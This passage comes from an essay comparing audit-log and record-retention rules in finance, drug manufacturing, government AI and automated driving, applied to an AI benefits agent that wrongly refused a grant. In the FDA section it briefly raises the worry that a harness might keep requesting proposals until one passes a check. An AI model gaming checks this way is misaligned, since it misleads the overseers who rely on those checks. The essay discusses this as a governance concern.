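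How long a record must be kept also depends on its type. Brokers must keep their main ledgers for six years and their business messages for three, and both must be easily accessible for the first two years. Brokers also produce reports to look for unusual activity in customers' accounts, and they must keep each one for 18 months or be able to produce it again. If a broker changes software and can no longer reproduce an old report in any format, it must hand over the parameters that generated the report. The benefits office could similarly keep a retired model's settings, though these wouldn't let an investigator re-run the refusal.

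### Two records of the same order

Unlike the SEC's rule, EU law on algorithmic trading creates a second record from another organisation. The Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires high-frequency trading firms to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order they place, including cancelled orders. A 2017 regulation sets the retention period at five years. The records identify the person or algorithm responsible for each decision to trade.

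The exchange that receives the order must also keep its own record for five years. A regulator who doubts the firm's account can compare the two records. The EU's original clock rules under MiFID II required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, so that investigators could put entries from different companies in chronological order.

This is close to the independent record that Dai and colleagues built, and it takes little extra work because every order has to reach someone else's computer anyway. A grant payment also reaches an outside computer, the bank's. When the office refuses a grant, it writes to the household, but no other organisation automatically learns which documents the agent used, so the office would have to build a second record.

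The 2017 regulation also requires trading firms to monitor their algorithms in real time. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must do this, with alerts within five seconds of the event. The benefits office had no such alert when its archive search failed.

### Rules that require a reader

NIST's catalogue of security controls, *Special Publication 800-53*, is mandatory for most US federal information systems and widely used elsewhere. Its current edition, Revision 5, has a family of controls for audit records. Each record must show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. The organisation must protect the log from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. For high-impact systems, it must also protect the log cryptographically and keep a copy on a physically separate system.

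Control AU-6 requires the organisation to review and analyse these records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity and to report the findings to named roles. The catalogue lets each organisation set the review frequency, but FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, requires reviews "at least weekly".

That rule does require someone to read the log, but mostly to look for intruders and misuse. The July refusal came from an authorised agent doing its usual work, so a security analyst could read the log every Monday and see nothing unusual. To catch it, the office would have to define "inappropriate" to include a refusal that conflicts with the payslip.

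Agencies have also been slow to build the logs that such a review needs. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed an August 2023 deadline for the most advanced level of event logging, and that 17 had not even reached the basic level. These figures show that a binding deadline may not produce the logs on time, but they don't measure compliance with AU-6, because the deadline came from a separate White House instruction.

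Drug manufacturers have more useful guidance on when to read audit trails. FDA's nonbinding *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) compares checking an audit trail to checking the cross-outs on a paper form. Whoever reviews a production record should also review its audit trail each time. Since the regulations require a data review before a company releases a batch, someone should read the relevant audit trail before then too.

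Reviewers therefore check the batch before it can cause harm, and they can reject it. The benefits office could treat each day's refusal letters as a batch. Suppose it refuses 100 applications a day, about 2.25% of them wrongly, and a reviewer reads ten of the letters before they go out. Her sample has about a 20% chance of including a wrong refusal on any one day, and about a 99% chance of including at least one over 20 working days. If she recognises the error, the office can hold the rest of that day's letters until it has checked them for similar errors.

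In its guidance, the FDA also says that system administrators should be independent of the people responsible for a record's content. It rejects shared logins for any action the company must be able to trace to one person. The benefits office could adopt both measures without new technology.

### What inspectors found

A rule can require a log and its review without changing what people do. The 2018 guidance reported that FDA inspectors had found more and more data-integrity violations in recent years, about two decades after the audit-trail clause took effect. This may be partly because inspectors had started to look harder. The FDA had also announced in 2003 that it would not enforce Part 11's audit-trail clause in certain circumstances while it reconsidered the regulation. Companies still had to follow the underlying rules on drug production, and recent warning letters cite those rules.

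One such letter, FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), concerns a drug manufacturer in Illinois. Laboratory staff shared a login on equipment that tested drugs for impurities. Analysts had administrator rights that let them change and delete data, and inspectors found deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. The company had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails.

On another instrument, the audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the company's own records showed drug tests on it that week. An analyst said the system often crashed. Either the instrument had failed to record real tests, or someone had written down tests that never took place. It is unclear from the letter which happened, but the inspectors could see the problem because they had two records to compare.

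Ava's analysts also ran "trial injections," testing a sample before the official test. In one case, the first trial gave a result outside the permitted range. The analyst ran a second trial, then repeated the test and reported a result within the range. The company neither reported nor investigated the earlier failures. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. The benefits office should have a similar worry about a harness that keeps asking for new proposals until one passes the check. The FDA's rules require the company to keep every result, including obvious errors, and to have a documented scientific reason for disregarding one.

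The FDA told Ava to have an independent party review all trial injections from the past five years for the affected tests, including those behind batches the company had already released. It also asked whether the people responsible could still influence the data. *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion and Data Changes* reports that four days earlier, the FDA had sent a French company, Fareva Amboise, a letter with a similar complaint about access to computer records.

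At the Czech company Interpharm Praha, the audit trail worked. According to the trade report *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*, it contained around 9,000 entries, more than 5,000 of which recorded actions such as deleting data or redrawing measurements by hand. Some manual adjustments in a laboratory are legitimate, so these entries can't all be assumed to record fraud. Still, the staff often used their ability to change results on a system that recorded what they did. They may not have known about the trail, or may have assumed nobody would read it.

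The FDA sends warning letters to companies where it has found serious problems, so the letters can't show how common these practices are. They are better evidence that audit trails help the inspectors who read them than that audit trails deter anyone.

In finance, the problem was that employees avoided the archive altogether. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep all messages about their business. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that employees, including senior supervisors, had discussed business on personal phones through text messages and WhatsApp, and it agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over similar failures, with penalties of over $2 billion. An unalterable archive couldn't preserve these messages because they never reached it. The penalties gave firms a strong reason to change, but they don't show whether employees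 now use the approved channels.

### Canada and Australia on government decisions

The rules so far cover trades, drugs and computer security, but Canada's federal government has one for decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that make or assist with administrative decisions, which would include a federal version of the hardship grant. The provisions described here come from the April 2024 text. Details may have changed since, because GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a government wiki page, gives late spring 2025 as the planned date for publishing the results of a further review.

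The directive requires a department to document its system's decisions and keep the data traceable and protected. It does not list the fields to record, and it leaves retention to other federal policies. It also requires the department to monitor outcomes on a schedule, which could reveal more than reading individual entries. For example, a department that compared refusals across groups might notice that households with family loans almost never got a grant.

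The directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. At every level, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone the head of the department designates, is answerable for these duties, so an investigator doesn't have to work out from a log who should have arranged the monitoring.

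Its rules on proprietary software are unusually helpful to investigators. The department must receive and safeguard every released version, and the government must keep the right to test those versions, or let outside experts test them, for an audit or a court case. If these rules cover the trained network, retiring the model wouldn't prevent investigators from re-running the July refusal. It is less clear how a department could comply if it only rents access to a model on someone else's servers.

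Under *Statement 4* of Australia's technical standard for AI in government, agencies "must" provide end-to-end auditability, which "may include" logging and the review of logs. The logs may cover "enabling or disabling" the capture of inputs and outputs, as well as changes to the system, including who made them, on what authority and why. The list is good, but the rule is weak because the items are optional, and an agency could leave out half of them and still argue that its system was auditable.

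### A log of who was driving

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves in a motorway lane while the driver attends to something else. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the automated system starts and stops, why it stops, and when it demands that the driver take over. It also records emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures, but it doesn't have to store video of the road or the software's calculations. A log of a crash might look like this:

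| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 13:40:05 | Automated system on |
| 14:03:08 | System demands that the driver take over: unplanned event |
| 14:03:14 | System off: driver has taken the steering wheel |
| 14:03:20 | Collision |

These four lines establish that the driver had been in control for six seconds when the car crashed. Hours of road video wouldn't establish this, because they don't show whether a person or the software was steering. In the terms of Nian and colleagues' proposition, answering the question requires only two fields, the state of control and the time, and the log has both.

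The log also works because lawmakers and engineers agreed beforehand on what each state means. The car has to handle the driving while the system is on, and the driver has to respond when it issues a takeover demand. Even a much more detailed log at the benefits office would not settle the matter, because no rule establishes whether the caseworker's approval makes her responsible for a search that failed before she saw the case.

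A driver can be in control without being at fault, however. The driver in this example had six seconds to deal with a situation the software had driven into. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles and similar obstacles, and reported in 2022 that on average Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact. The UN rule doesn't cover Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system whose drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout. But these crashes show how misleading "the human was in control" could be without the time of the handover.

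The car writes this log itself, so the manufacturer builds both the driving system and the system that records it. The regulation requires that the data be protected against manipulation and that investigators be able to read it after a severe crash, even without the car's main power supply. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. Access depends on national law. German law mandates records of who was in control and requires that they be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

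The benefits office could keep a similar record of whether the agent alone or a named caseworker decided each case, and when each handover happened. It would also need a written rule on who is answerable when the agent decides alone and when a caseworker decides. For the July refusal, the record would show that the agent decided alone, and the rule could make the head of the office answerable. For the June payment, the rule should make the caseworker answerable for what her screen showed her and the office answerable for the missing search. If the rule left out the office's responsibility, a short log would make it even easier to blame the caseworker.

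### Certified processes and correct decisions

*ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard, instead regulates an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs its AI. European standards bodies approved the standard without changes in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023, European edition), though adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

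The standard requires internal audits, management reviews and corrective action when something goes wrong. One of its listed controls covers event logs. The organisation decides at which stages to keep them, but should keep them at least while the system is in use. The organisation can omit a control if it justifies this in writing. According to the standard's introduction, an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

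A certifier who visits the benefits office would look for evidence that these processes exist and that staff follow them. She might read the logging policy, the minutes of a management review and a few sample cases. The office could deserve its certificate and still have refused the household unlawfully in July. To verify that refusal, someone has to open the case and compare the household's net pay with the limit.

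Drug regulation makes the same distinction. According to the FDA's 2018 guidance, testing production software can show that the platform meets its specification, but not that a particular production record it generates contains the correct calculations. The company therefore has to check the workflow that produces the record too.

Verification has the opposite limit. If the audit office checks and corrects the July refusal, it learns little about the other 1,999 refusals that month. A working process for sampling, complaints and corrections could help in all of those cases, and a certifier is better placed than the household to find out whether the office has one. But a certificate does not show whether a particular decision was correct, so an organisation cannot resolve a complaint about one decision by showing its certificate.

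IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to addressing individual cases. It defines testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of several groups, including users, the public, accident investigators and lawyers. A benefits agent might reach a high level for investigators because it records its runs in detail, but a low level for applicants who want to know why it refused them. These levels would describe what information is available to each group, but someone in the group would still have to examine it.

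### The rules side by side

The table gives each rule's own answers, so "not specified" doesn't rule out a duty under another law.

| Rule | Which events? | Who writes the record? | What protects it? | How long? | Who must read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive (2024 text) | Decisions; no list of fields | The department | General duty to protect data | Other federal policies decide | Department monitors outcomes on a schedule |
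| Australia's Statement 4 | Optional list, including inputs, outputs and system changes | The agency | Not specified | Not specified | Review of logs is optional |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Events the organisation selects | The organisation's systems | Access limits; for high-impact systems, also cryptography and a separate copy | Organisation decides | Organisation's reviewers, as often as it decides |
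| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Required business records and, under the audit-trail option, every change to them | The broker | WORM storage or a full history of changes | Mostly three or six years | Regulators may demand records; no routine reader |
| EU rules on high-frequency trading | Every order, including cancellations | The firm and, separately, the exchange | Approved format; a second record for comparison | Five years | Regulators on request; staff monitor live trading |
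| 21 CFR Part 11 | Creation, change and deletion of records | The computer, independently of the operator | Secure trail; changes can't hide earlier entries | At least as long as the record | FDA may inspect; its guidance adds review by the company |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, takeover demands, emergencies, collisions, failures | The car | Protection against manipulation and crash damage | Until newer entries replace it; national law may add limits | Nobody routinely; national law governs access |
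| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation decides | The organisation | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Internal auditors and managers review the process |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Depends on the level and the group | The system or its designer | Depends on the level | No general period | Assessor checks the level of transparency |
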